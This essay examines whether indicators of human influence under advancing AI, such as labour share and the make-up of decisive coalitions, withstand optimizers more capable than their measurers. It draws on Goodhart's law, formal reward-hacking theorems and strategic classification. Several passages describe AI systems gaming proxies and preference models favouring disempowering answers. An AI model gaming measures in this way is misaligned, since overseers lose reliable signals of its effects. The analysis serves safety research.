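# Whether indicators of human influence can withstand optimizers more capable than the people who measure them

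## What are indicators of human influence, and what would it mean for them to fail?

An indicator of human influence is a number or rating, collected by a fixed procedure, that tracks how far people's wants and decisions still change what the economy, culture and the state do. Labour's share of national income and the proportion of popular songs composed by people rather than AI systems are two candidates. Nobody can observe human influence directly, so each of these numbers is a proxy for it. An indicator fails when its value stays reassuring while human influence falls or, more generally, when its value is no longer evidence of whether that influence is high or low.

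Interest in indicators of human influence comes from a worry about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of that influence as AI replaces people in the roles that gave it to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) contrasts this with the more familiar scenario in which an AI system seizes power abruptly. People influence their institutions partly by explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because economies, states and cultures have so far needed human participation to function. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep them tolerably content, whatever its constitution provides. If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, that reason weakens. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a manager who keeps a human team out of principle loses business to one who switches to AI,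 and states and film studios face similar pressure.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios in which people gradually lose influence assume uninterrupted technical progress, which is unlikely when technology develops within a wider society that can hinder it. The objection affects how fast people would lose influence, but measurement would still be useful, because a society needs to know what a technology is doing in order to slow or redirect it.

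### The proposed metrics

Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching each domain with its own metrics:

- For the economy, labour's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, the scale of AI spending without human supervision, and the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries.
- For culture, the proportion of widely consumed content that AI systems primarily create, how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems become, and changes in the way culture passes from one group to another.
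- For the state, the complexity of legislation (as a proxy for whether people can still understand it), the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security services, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes.

Some of these indicators are much closer to being usable than others. Statistical agencies already publish labour's share of GDP, but no agency has a settled rule for deciding when an AI system has "primarily" made a corporate decision. A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, aims to gather such metrics in one place.

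In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) observe that no widely accepted metrics for this erosion exist. They build three from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group that can settle an outcome if its members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it loses that power when any member leaves. The three metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition.

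A lending committee of five that decides by majority shows what this adds to a head count. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions, all wholly human if every member is human. If AI systems take two of the seats, people still hold 60 per cent of them, but only one of the ten coalitions is wholly human. The other nine each need an AI system's vote. If AI systems take a third seat, they can decide without any human votes, and people can no longer decide anything alone. At the extreme, Moon and Boudreaux identify a terminal state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice.

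### The missing reference point

Kulveit and colleagues concede that, because gradual disempowerment would involve an entire civilization, the people measuring it "lack external reference points". This affects every indicator on the list. A thermometer maker can calibrate the instrument in ice water and boiling water, but nobody has a civilization with a known amount of human influence, or a second copy of this one without AI, to check how much influence a labour share of 50 per cent indicates. The historical record is of limited help because it comes from a period when people did nearly all the work. If wages and influence moved together then, the reason may be that employers needed workers, and AI could remove that need.

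*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that humanity as a whole has no defined locus of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop. An auditor can compare a company's results with its stated goals and its board's orders, but humanity has no equivalent goals or orders to compare results with.

An uncalibrated indicator, even a narrow one with excellent data, can show a change without showing what caused it or how close it is to a dangerous level. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In a separate set of conversations on which users had submitted feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The researchers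 could not say why. New models came out around that time, but the mix of people sending feedback or users' trust in AI may also have changed. It is also unknown what level would be dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues list the search for tipping points, beyond which human influence is critically compromised, among the tasks for future research.

### Adoption and displacement

Many of the proposed indicators measure how much people use AI, but heavy use can leave people with more influence or with less. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises this objection using the example of programming. If everyone used AI to write all their code, that alone would not show that they had lost anything important, and many would welcome it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this problem by listing, as an open research question, how to distinguish AI that augments people's abilities from AI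 that displaces their influence.

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic, or their actions are misaligned with their values. By this definition, losing a skill is different from losing power. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS has lost a skill but no power. Someone who lets an AI system draft a public comment on a forest development, and submits a text that misstates their view, has lost power over that decision even though they kept all their skills. A usage statistic would count both cases as AI adoption. The researchers' own measure distinguishes them better and gives a far smaller number. The most common severe problem, the potential for a distorted view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. This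 measure is also limited, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next, and a population of clear-headed individuals could still have no say in how the economy runs.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes supplementing adoption figures with interviews, people's own reports of disempowerment, checks on whether people can predict what a system will do, and tests of whether human overseers notice planted errors. Self-report looks the weakest of these. In the feedback Sharma and colleagues studied, users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to the average conversation. A survey asking the same users whether AI served them well might have counted those conversations as successes.

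### From Goodhart to Strathern

The difficulties described so far would exist even if nobody cared what the indicators showed. Goodhart's law applies when somebody does care. It is the claim that a measure loses its value as a measure once it becomes a target.

Goodhart's law originated in monetary policy. In 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, and Andrew Crockett studied whether the quantity of money predicted changes in output and prices. According to Hartmann, Huang and Schoenmaker (2018), in *The Changing Fortunes of Central Banking*, the first results suggested quite a stable relationship. Central banks were adopting money supply targets to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart's own recollection, reposted as *Goodhart's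 law* (2018), is that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that any stable pattern economists find in past data "will tend to collapse" once the authorities use it to control something. He meant this as a humorous aside and based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

An indicator can fail without anyone cheating. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, imagines a country where sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later. The correlation is real, so a government that wants fewer births restricts the sale of rings, and couples marry without them. The correlation depended on customs that the policy gave people a reason to change. Labour's share of GDP could fail as an indicator in the same way. A government alarmed by its fall might subsidise jobs in which people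 do nothing that matters. Wages would recover, but workers would not regain the leverage that wages used to reflect.

Keith Hoskin, writing in 1996 on the history of accountability, extended the remark from monetary statistics to every measure that becomes a target. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the familiar wording a year later, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the 2.1, the second-highest class of British undergraduate degree. The more a 2.1 becomes what everyone expects, the worse it distinguishes one student from another. This too can happen when students are honest, because a grade that nearly everyone gets carries little information.

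Strathern's larger subject was the spread of audit through British universities, whose teaching, research and administration had come under national scrutiny. She pointed out that such audits examine an institution's provision for education more than the education itself. She also argued that audit does more than monitor, and has "a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". An official programme to document human participation could do similar harm if people spent their days participating for the record.

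Strathern's sentence is an observation about institutions, not a theorem. It doesn't specify how hard people must pursue the target before the measure degrades, or how quickly that happens, and later formal versions depend on assumptions it doesn't mention. Taken literally, it is also too strong. *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, an essay on management, points out that Goodhart advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have opposed all targets. A vaccination programme that aims to cut smallpox cases does not make the case count a worse measure of smallpox. On this reading, the law applies to proxies but not to direct measures of the goal. A commenter replied that officials only ever see reported cases, and can lower those by testing less. The narrower reading is the better one, but it helps little here, because human influence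 has no direct measure equivalent to the case count, and every metric listed above is a proxy.

### Who pushes on an indicator

An optimizer is any person, firm, state, AI system or selection process that pushes an indicator toward a favourable value. Optimization pressure is how hard the optimizer searches for a better score and how wide a range of options it searches. Most of the proposed metrics are under little pressure now, since a firm gains little by misreporting how many of its decisions humans make.

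Regulation would put pressure on indicators of human influence that were previously used only for information, because someone's licence or tax bill would depend on them. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in the decisive coalitions of high-stakes fields such as military operations and critical infrastructure. Once a law contains such a minimum, people can gain or lose money depending on how "human presence" is defined. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that limit AI's role to create incentives to circumvent them, because following the rules means giving up profit.

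A firm has the most obvious motive to game the requirement, which means improving the score without improving what the score should measure. It can keep the required people on the committee and let an AI system choose which options they see. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control and describe it as one of three ways AI reduces human agency. States often both collect the indicator and answer for it. Goodhart noted that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they met it, and may not intervene when they see those they regulate manipulating the result. An AI system becomes an optimizer when its developers train it on a score or its owner tells it to reach one. It may then search more options than any compliance department could. The capability gap is the amount by which an optimizer surpasses the measurer in relevant knowledge, planning or computation.

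Market selection can undermine an indicator without anyone intending it. Suppose a hundred firms respond to a participation rule in a hundred different ways, all in good faith. Some arrangements happen to satisfy the auditors while leaving almost everything to machines. Those firms have lower costs, so they grow, and others copy them. The outcome looks like gaming, but an investigator would find no evidence of intent. *Human empowerment in an AI society* describes a similar problem in consumer markets, where people's purchases and clicks are imperfect proxies for what they want, and competition over those proxies can reliably leave them worse off. The thumbs-up data show how this could happen with AI assistants. Developers commonly train them with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will favour. Sharma and colleagues found that even a preference model trained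 for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

### Three senses of "resist"

Saying that an indicator resists an optimizer can mean three things, and people who disagree about whether indicators can work often have different meanings in mind.

In the most direct sense, an indicator withstands optimization if it stays informative under the expected pressure, so that its value should still change a well-informed reader's estimate of human influence. It can be somewhat distorted and still meet this standard. If every firm overstates human participation by about the same amount, the levels are wrong but the trend and the ranking are still usable. Nor does the indicator have to withstand unlimited pressure. A crudely designed metric can pass while nobody has much reason to manipulate it, then fail once a tax depends on it.

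In a second, economic sense, an indicator resists gaming if G, the cost of faking human control, including the expected penalty, is greater than C, the cost of actually keeping people in charge. Better AI can undermine this condition in two ways. It can make convincing records cheaper to produce, which lowers G, and as machines outperform people, leaving decisions to people sacrifices more performance, which raises C. The condition also protects only against optimizers that weigh these costs. A government that badly wants a good score may fake compliance even when G exceeds C.

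The last meaning is that someone detects the gaming in time to act. Here the indicator may be easy to fool and may even mislead for a while, as long as people can detect the problem and respond before the loss becomes irreversible. Monetary targets arguably met this standard, since economists saw the relationships break and central banks could change course. With human influence, no one knows when the loss would become irreversible, and the signs may be faint. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that decreases in human control may be too subtle to detect before people have ceded their authority. The time needed to respond can also grow. Moon and Boudreaux advise organisations to test whether they could still restore human decision-making, which would require them to have kept the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge.

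## Do the mathematical results show that every fixed measure must fail?

The main theorems show only that certain measures fail when an optimizer maximizes them hard enough, and each theorem depends on assumptions about the measure's errors, the optimizer's options or the structure of human values. Goodhart's law is not universally true, because in some simple cases a proxy stays useful however hard an optimizer maximizes it. It is not yet known which assumptions fit indicators of human influence.

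### Goal plus error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write a measure as M = G + ξ, where M is the score, G is the goal that the score should reflect (not, in this section, the cost of faking), and ξ (xi) is the error. Suppose a regulator scores thousands of firms on how much their human staff really decide. Each firm's score is its true level G plus an error that makes the score too high or too low. El-Mhamdi and Hoang model optimization as selection. They keep only the options with the highest scores and look at the average G among them. A stricter cut-off means more optimization pressure. The selection could come from a market that rewards high scorers, or from a single firm searching through thousands of ways to organise itself.

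*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that is the same for every option does no harm, even under maximization, because it doesn't change their ranking. Errors can do harm only if they vary between options, and then it matters how common very large errors are.

Suppose the goal G and the error ξ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Goal and error are then interchangeable, so the expected goal at score m is m/2. A positive score overstates the goal on average, but the expected goal still rises without limit as the score rises.

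Now give the error a heavy tail, which means that extreme values are much less rare. The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve in the middle, but about one draw in 314 exceeds 100. A standard normal variable exceeds even 5 only about once in 3.5 million draws. With the same normal goal and a Cauchy error, the expected goal rises at first and then falls back towards its average of zero:

| Score m | Expected goal, normal error | Expected goal, Cauchy error |
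|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, a score of 10 most likely comes from a goal of 5 and an error of 5. If the error follows a Cauchy distribution instead, the score most likely comes from a firm with ordinary human influence and an enormous error. The highest-scoring firms then have little more human influence than firms picked at random.

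Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that both patterns hold well beyond these two examples, provided the goal and the error are independent. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal a sufficiently lighter one, the expected goal returns to its ordinary average as the cut-off rises. If the error's tail thins out fast enough and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal rises without limit. The "catastrophe" in the title refers to the first case, where optimization ultimately achieves nothing but leaves the expected goal no lower than before.

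### Strong, weak, benign and absent

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sorts the possible outcomes into four forms. Goodhart's law is absent when the score still tracks the goal among the top scorers and the goal approaches its maximum. This happens when the goal is heavy-tailed and the error is light-tailed, so that a few firms with exceptionally high human influence dominate the top of the ranking.

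The example with two normal distributions is the benign form. The expected goal keeps rising, but the correlation between score and goal among top scorers shrinks towards zero. That correlation is 0.71 across all firms and about 0.30 among the top 1 per cent. In the weak form the expected goal stays below its maximum, as with the Cauchy error, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier used "strong" for any case in which pushing the score higher lowers the goal. The Cauchy example is strong in that sense but weak in the newer one. The difference matters a lot to a regulator, because losing the gains from a policy is much less serious than ending up worse off than without it.

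El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how strict selection can be before the decline begins. For a goal with a fixed range and an error with a heavy tail, they suggest never selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between score and goal. A correlation of 0.9 permits selecting roughly the top half, and 0.99 the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which is unrealistic for a social statistic. But the rule is specific to that case, and when they gave the goal a heavy tail as well, the decline began only at around the top one in four million.

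The results above assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is doubtful here. A firm that leaves its decisions to people has little reason to overstate their influence, while a firm run by machines has every reason to look for the largest overstatement it can find. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if extreme errors are most common where the goal is worst, the expected goal can fall without limit, even when errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi work out a case in which large errors accompany small values of the goal. With one choice of their parameters, doubling an already high score cuts the expected goal to a quarter. A lighter tail makes the fall faster, the opposite of what one would expect from the independent case.

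Dependence between the goal and the error does not always have this effect. If the two are jointly normal, each extra point of score changes the expected value of the goal by the same amount at every level. So if the proxy is positively correlated with the goal, a higher score always predicts a higher expected value. The damage comes from dependence at extreme values, where measurers have the least data.

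Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong form is the plausible default for general-purpose AI. They reason that a proxy leaves many aspects of behaviour unconstrained and that the error can grow along any of them. They also argue that nobody can measure the error's tail or locate the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal. They acknowledge that the proofs cover specific families of distributions. Their argument that the breaking point can't be located in advance is persuasive, but their case for a default is weaker, because ignorance of the tail is not evidence that it is heavy.

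Some evidence suggests that a fixed measure need not fail. Kwa and his co-authors examined two open reward models, programs that score the answers of language models, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. They take this as a strong hint, though not proof, that the errors are light-tailed too. A statistical agency could run the same check on its own indicators without knowing the true values. But it would be checking scores that firms produced under little pressure, and more pressure may change the tail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressures it will face.

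Many of the proposed indicators cannot have a heavy tail because they are bounded. Labour's share of GDP and the proportion of board seats that people hold both lie between 0 and 100 per cent. A cap on the score rules out the catastrophe that Kwa and colleagues describe, but firms may crowd together at the cap. The important question is then how many of the firms reporting 100 per cent have earned it, which can't be settled by theorems about ever higher scores.

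### What the measure leaves out

So far the error has been a random quantity added to the goal. Often, though, it arises because the measure covers only part of what people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a world with several attributes, all of which people value, and a robot that maximizes a proxy including only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value.

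If the robot settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is provably at its floor. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase a measured one, and raise its score, so the state would not be final.

The paper's example is a content platform whose designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being equally. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, so their total is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the proxy counts only revenue and quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, the optimizer raises these two to about 7.1 each and lowers the other two to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

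In this example the floors limit the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify when an incomplete proxy leads to arbitrarily large losses. Every sufficiently extreme state of the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns usually satisfy the first condition, because each further gain in a measured attribute is worth less but still takes resources from something else.

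Human influence has many parts, and any list of indicators will leave some out. A firm that must keep people on its committees, for example, can save money by keeping them less informed about what they approve. The theorem assumes that the attributes compete for resources. If keeping committee members well informed cost nothing, leaving their knowledge out of the measure would do no harm. But human control becomes more expensive as AI improves, so this assumption will become more accurate over time.

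Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid failure. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute fixed, any gain in the proxy is a real gain, though it is hard to protect a large set of things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, people can keep revising the proxy so that it covers whatever matters most at the moment. This provably helps if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The guarantee no longer applies if an optimizer moves faster than people can revise their indicators.

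### Proxies that never mislead

A more ambitious hope is for a proxy that is incomplete but never counts a loss as a gain. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show that such proxies are rare. They call a goal and a proxy hackable if the two rank at least one pair of courses of action in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

In their cleaning robot example, the owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic earns the robot more reward than cleaning both other rooms, but the owner prefers the reverse, so this pair of proxy and true reward is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, no such reversal exists, and the proxy is safe even though it leaves out the kitchen.

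The proxy is no longer safe once the robot may act at random. One plan is to clean only the kitchen every day, and another is to clean only the attic on half of the days. The owner values the first plan at 1 and the second at 0.5, but the proxy scores the second higher, giving it 0.5 and the first 0.

Skalse and his co-authors prove that this holds generally. If the optimizer can choose from all randomized policies, or from any set of policies that includes a small continuous region of them, an unhackable proxy is either constant or ranks all policies exactly as the goal does. A constant proxy is useless, and one that reproduces the whole ranking hardly simplifies the goal. The result holds because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Two such sums with different weights increase in different directions, so within any continuous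 region some change of policy raises one and lowers the other.

Useful unhackable proxies exist when the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small condition missing from the original theorem about finite lists, and rederives the impossibility result as a special case of a broader theory. A regulator who could restrict firms to a short list of approved arrangements would be in the easier, finite case, but firms and AI systems normally have a continuum of options.

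The impossibility result is sound but shows less than it may seem to. A single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the optimizer is to find it. Skalse and his co-authors call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a good definition would count behavior as hacking only when the true reward falls below a threshold. A threshold suits human influence better, because a society can tolerate an indicator that sometimes misranks two well-run firms, but not one that stays high while people lose the ability to recover control.

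### How much a safe proxy must contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, work with such a threshold. A designer has preferences over outcomes, each with a true value between −1 and 1. An agent receives a proxy for these preferences, knows how the world works and does whatever maximizes the proxy. If the average true value of the result is to reach the threshold, then under their assumptions the proxy must satisfy

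I ≥ (1/p) × D(v, b)

The terms are as follows:

- I is the information, in bits, that the proxy carries about the designer's true preferences. The answer to a yes-or-no question supplies at most one bit.
- v is the safety threshold, the lowest average true value that does not count as a catastrophe. It can be no higher than the value people would get from an agent that knows nothing about the world and so does little good or harm.
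- b is the baseline term. It is the average true value that results when the capable agent maximizes an objective unrelated to what people want (the best such objective), plus half the standard deviation of that value.
- p is attainability. For each outcome, take the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the worlds it might be in. p is that figure for the most attainable outcome.
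- D(v, b) measures how far apart the threshold and the baseline are. It equals v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b)).

If the threshold is 0.5, the baseline term is 0.01 and attainability is one in a million, then D is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505) = 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits. Dividing D by the attainability gives about 2.3 million bits.

The designer must in effect supply a list of acceptable outcomes. Acceptable outcomes are rare, so specifying each one takes some bits of information. Any single outcome on the list will probably turn out to be unattainable, so the list needs about a million of them.

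Marklund and his co-authors conclude that a safe proxy requires a prohibitive amount of information. In the worked case it doesn't. The bound comes to 0.29 megabytes, less than many phone photographs. If people supplied the information by comparing pairs of outcomes, at one full bit and ten seconds per comparison, the minimum would take about 6,500 hours, or some four years of one person's work. The bound is only a minimum, and a proxy could meet it and still be unsafe. Still, the size of the number depends almost entirely on what one assumes about p and b:

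| Baseline term b | Attainability p | Minimum information (v = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | one in a million | 0.29 megabytes |
| one in a trillion | one in a million | 2.4 megabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a billion | 0.29 gigabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a quadrillion | 290 terabytes |

Marklund and his co-authors consider far larger quantities. In their example of a coding agent, an outcome is a whole history of prompts, data and logs. Specifying one outcome could take terabytes, and a sufficient list might need millions or billions of outcomes. For D alone to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline term would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. A very small baseline amounts to the assumption that human value is fragile, meaning that a world optimized for a slightly altered version of human values would be worthless by the original ones. *Fragility of Value under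 Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes this assumption as central to the argument that AI is dangerous. Nobody has measured b or p for any real institution.

### Testing the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences do not fit this assumption, because someone who objects to losing the vote in one possible future will object in millions of similar ones. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same value. The formula stays the same, but p now refers to reaching a group. They argue that p remains tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

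That is convincing for narrow groups and much less so for broad ones. For example, a capable agent could probably reach, almost at will, some future in which an elected legislature can still overrule the AI systems that work for the state. With p close to 1, the bound shrinks from 2.3 million bits to between two and three. A defender of the theorem can reply that such futures differ enormously in value, so they do not count as one group in the theorem's sense, and the agent will choose among them based on whatever else its proxy rewards. Both points are reasonable, and the bound is large if human values divide the possible futures into very many small groups, but small if a few broad conditions secure most of what matters.

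A less obvious assumption is that what people value is independent of what the agent can achieve. The two are probably related in practice, because people have spent centuries building courts, markets and parliaments to make the outcomes they want easier to reach.

The objective is also fixed, since the designer specifies it once, before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and his co-authors suggest continual updating as a promising remedy, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do, and statistical agencies already revise their definitions. The objective scores only outcomes, so the theorem does not cover a rule that judges the agent's actions directly.

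Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent maximizes its proxy completely and with full knowledge of its environment, which no firm or ministry does. More capable optimizers approach this limit. Another theorem in the same paper shows that sufficiently limited optimization can be safe and useful.

### Maximizing a proxy and learning from one

All these theorems concern an optimizer that chooses its actions based on the score. An indicator of human influence only has to inform the people who read it, and a proxy can be good evidence even if maximizing it would have terrible results.

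*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small example that shows the difference between using a proxy to measure quality and using it as a training target. An AI system gives one of three answers to a question. Two have probabilities of 49 per cent each and true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2 per cent and a quality of 0.4. A flawed proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. In ordinary use this proxy is informative, since its correlation with quality is about 0.88 and it ranks the two common answers correctly. If developers train the system to maximize the score, it always gives the third answer, and average quality drops from 0.74 to 0.4. A reader will take the score of 0.64 for a sign of excellence unless they know about the training.

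In the benign form of Goodhart's law, this reader can correct the scores by halving them, although the indicator is of little help in telling the top firms apart. When errors have a heavy tail, moderate scores remain evidence, but extremely high ones are nearly worthless as evidence and are instead a reason to send an inspector. When the worst firms produce the largest errors, a very high score is evidence of low human influence to anyone who knows the pattern. An indicator becomes worthless even to a perfectly informed reader when all firms get the same score regardless of their level of human influence. The theorems neither prove that this must happen nor rule it out.

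To make such corrections, the person reading the indicator has to know how hard others are pushing on it and by what means. This is hard to find out when the others are much more capable.

People who read an indicator can also mislead themselves when no adversary is present. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) describes a known result from decision analysis that whoever picks the option with the highest estimate will tend to overestimate its value, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. A ministry that studies the ten best-scoring firms as models for the rest has therefore selected them partly for errors that raised their scores.

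The information bound is also less restrictive for an indicator used only to inform people, because the bound applies to a target good enough for a powerful agent to maximize. An alarm that reports whether human influence has dropped below some level has to convey only one bit, and its designer does not need to describe every acceptable future. This advantage lasts only as long as nobody benefits from silencing the alarm.

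## Does the optimizer have to be more capable than the measurer to win?

An optimizer can defeat a more capable measurer if it moves second, meaning it can study a fixed measure and choose its response before the measurer changes it. The theorems about fixed measures address how hard an optimizer searches but not who has to commit first. In the board game Go, programs that lose to amateurs have beaten a system far stronger than any professional after training against a fixed copy of it. Capability still matters because it affects how easily the optimizer can respond and how well the measurer can anticipate the response.

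### Committing to a rule

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe gaming as a game with two moves. The measurer first publishes a rule f, which gives every possible record either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). An actor whose true record is x then submits the record x′ that maximizes

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x into x′. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so an actor facing rejection alters its record whenever it can reach an acceptable one for less than 2. The measurer wants to sort actors by their original records. Hardt and his co-authors give the example of a school that learns that children from homes with many books do better. If it starts counting books at admission, parents can buy an attic full of unread ones.

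Suppose a regulator wants to certify firms in which people make more than 50 of every 100 major decisions. The true figures are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each firm is willing to falsely record up to 20 machine decisions as human. If the regulator requires a recorded figure of 50, every firm above 30 can pass, and a fifth of all firms get a certificate they don't deserve. If it allows for the false entries and requires 70, only firms above 50 can pass, so the certificate is accurate even though firms between 50 and 70 still falsify their records to get it.

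This accuracy puts a burden on honest firms, since one with a true figure of 55 must invent 15 entries to get the certificate it has earned. The method in *Strategic Classification* has this effect in general. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) illustrates it with people who are fully qualified and can be identified as such, but must make extra effort because others might game the rule. The recorded figures also lose detail, because every firm with a true figure between 50 and 70 now reports exactly 70.

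The firm's intelligence enters this example only through the cost of a false entry. If AI makes convincing records cheaper, the regulator has to keep raising the requirement until it reaches the top of the scale:

| Cost of a false entry | False entries a firm will add | Requirement that certifies the right firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | up to 20 | 70 |
| 0.05 | up to 40 | 90 |
| 0.04 | up to 50 | 100 |
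| 0.02 | up to 100 | none |

At a cost of 0.02, practically every firm can report 100, and the certificate carries no information.

A shifted threshold works for a broad class of costs, which Hardt and his co-authors call separable. In the simplest case, each record has a fixed cost, and moving to a higher-cost record costs the difference. For separable costs, their algorithm efficiently learns a nearly optimal rule from examples. They tested it on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimates of the spammers' costs were wrong. For costs in general, however, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The actor has the easier problem, since it only needs to find the lowest-cost record that the published rule accepts,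 while the measurer has to predict how everyone would respond to every rule it might publish.

### Secrecy, chance and speed

A measurer could try to avoid this disadvantage by keeping the rule secret. Hardt and his co-authors doubt that secrecy lasts, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models both sides as learning from samples, with the actors estimating the hidden rule from whatever data they can get.

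The measurer can also choose among several rules at random. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) argues that committing to a single rule needlessly limits the measurer. But hiding which rule was drawn can backfire. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) recounts a 2023 result about a measurer that draws a new rule in every round. If actors see the draw before they respond, the gap between the measurer's error rate and that of the best fixed rule can shrink towards zero. Otherwise, they respond to the whole mix of rules, and the gap may remain constant.

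Updating faster than the optimizer is a more promising defense. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) that the order of moves depends on who updates more often. If an email provider leaves its spam filter alone for months, spammers can tailor their messages to it. If it retrains the filter every few hours and spammers adapt once a week, the spammers effectively move first, because most of their messages meet a filter that has already adjusted to their latest tactics. In one common statistical model, both sides prefer the outcome in which those being classified move first.

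Actors can still manipulate a fast measurer if they can predict its reactions. Zrnic and her co-authors cite ride-hailing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and logged back on. Their theory also assumes that the measurer can tell how quickly the actors adapt. An online platform often can, while a statistical agency that revises a definition every few years is almost bound to move first.

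### Telling gaming from improvement

In the certification example, every added entry was false. A real firm might respond to the rule by giving people more decisions, which is what the regulator wants. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference by comparing the true quality Y before and after the actors respond to a rule f:

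I(f) = average Y after the response − average Y before it

If I(f) is positive, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise it encourages gaming, even if every score has gone up.

The main example Miller and his co-authors give is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The rule improves applicants if contributing makes people better engineers, but if good engineers simply contribute more, it increases contributions without increasing skill. The company's existing data may show the same correlation in both cases. They prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering which variables cause which, because any reliable method for designing such rules could also be used to discover the causes.

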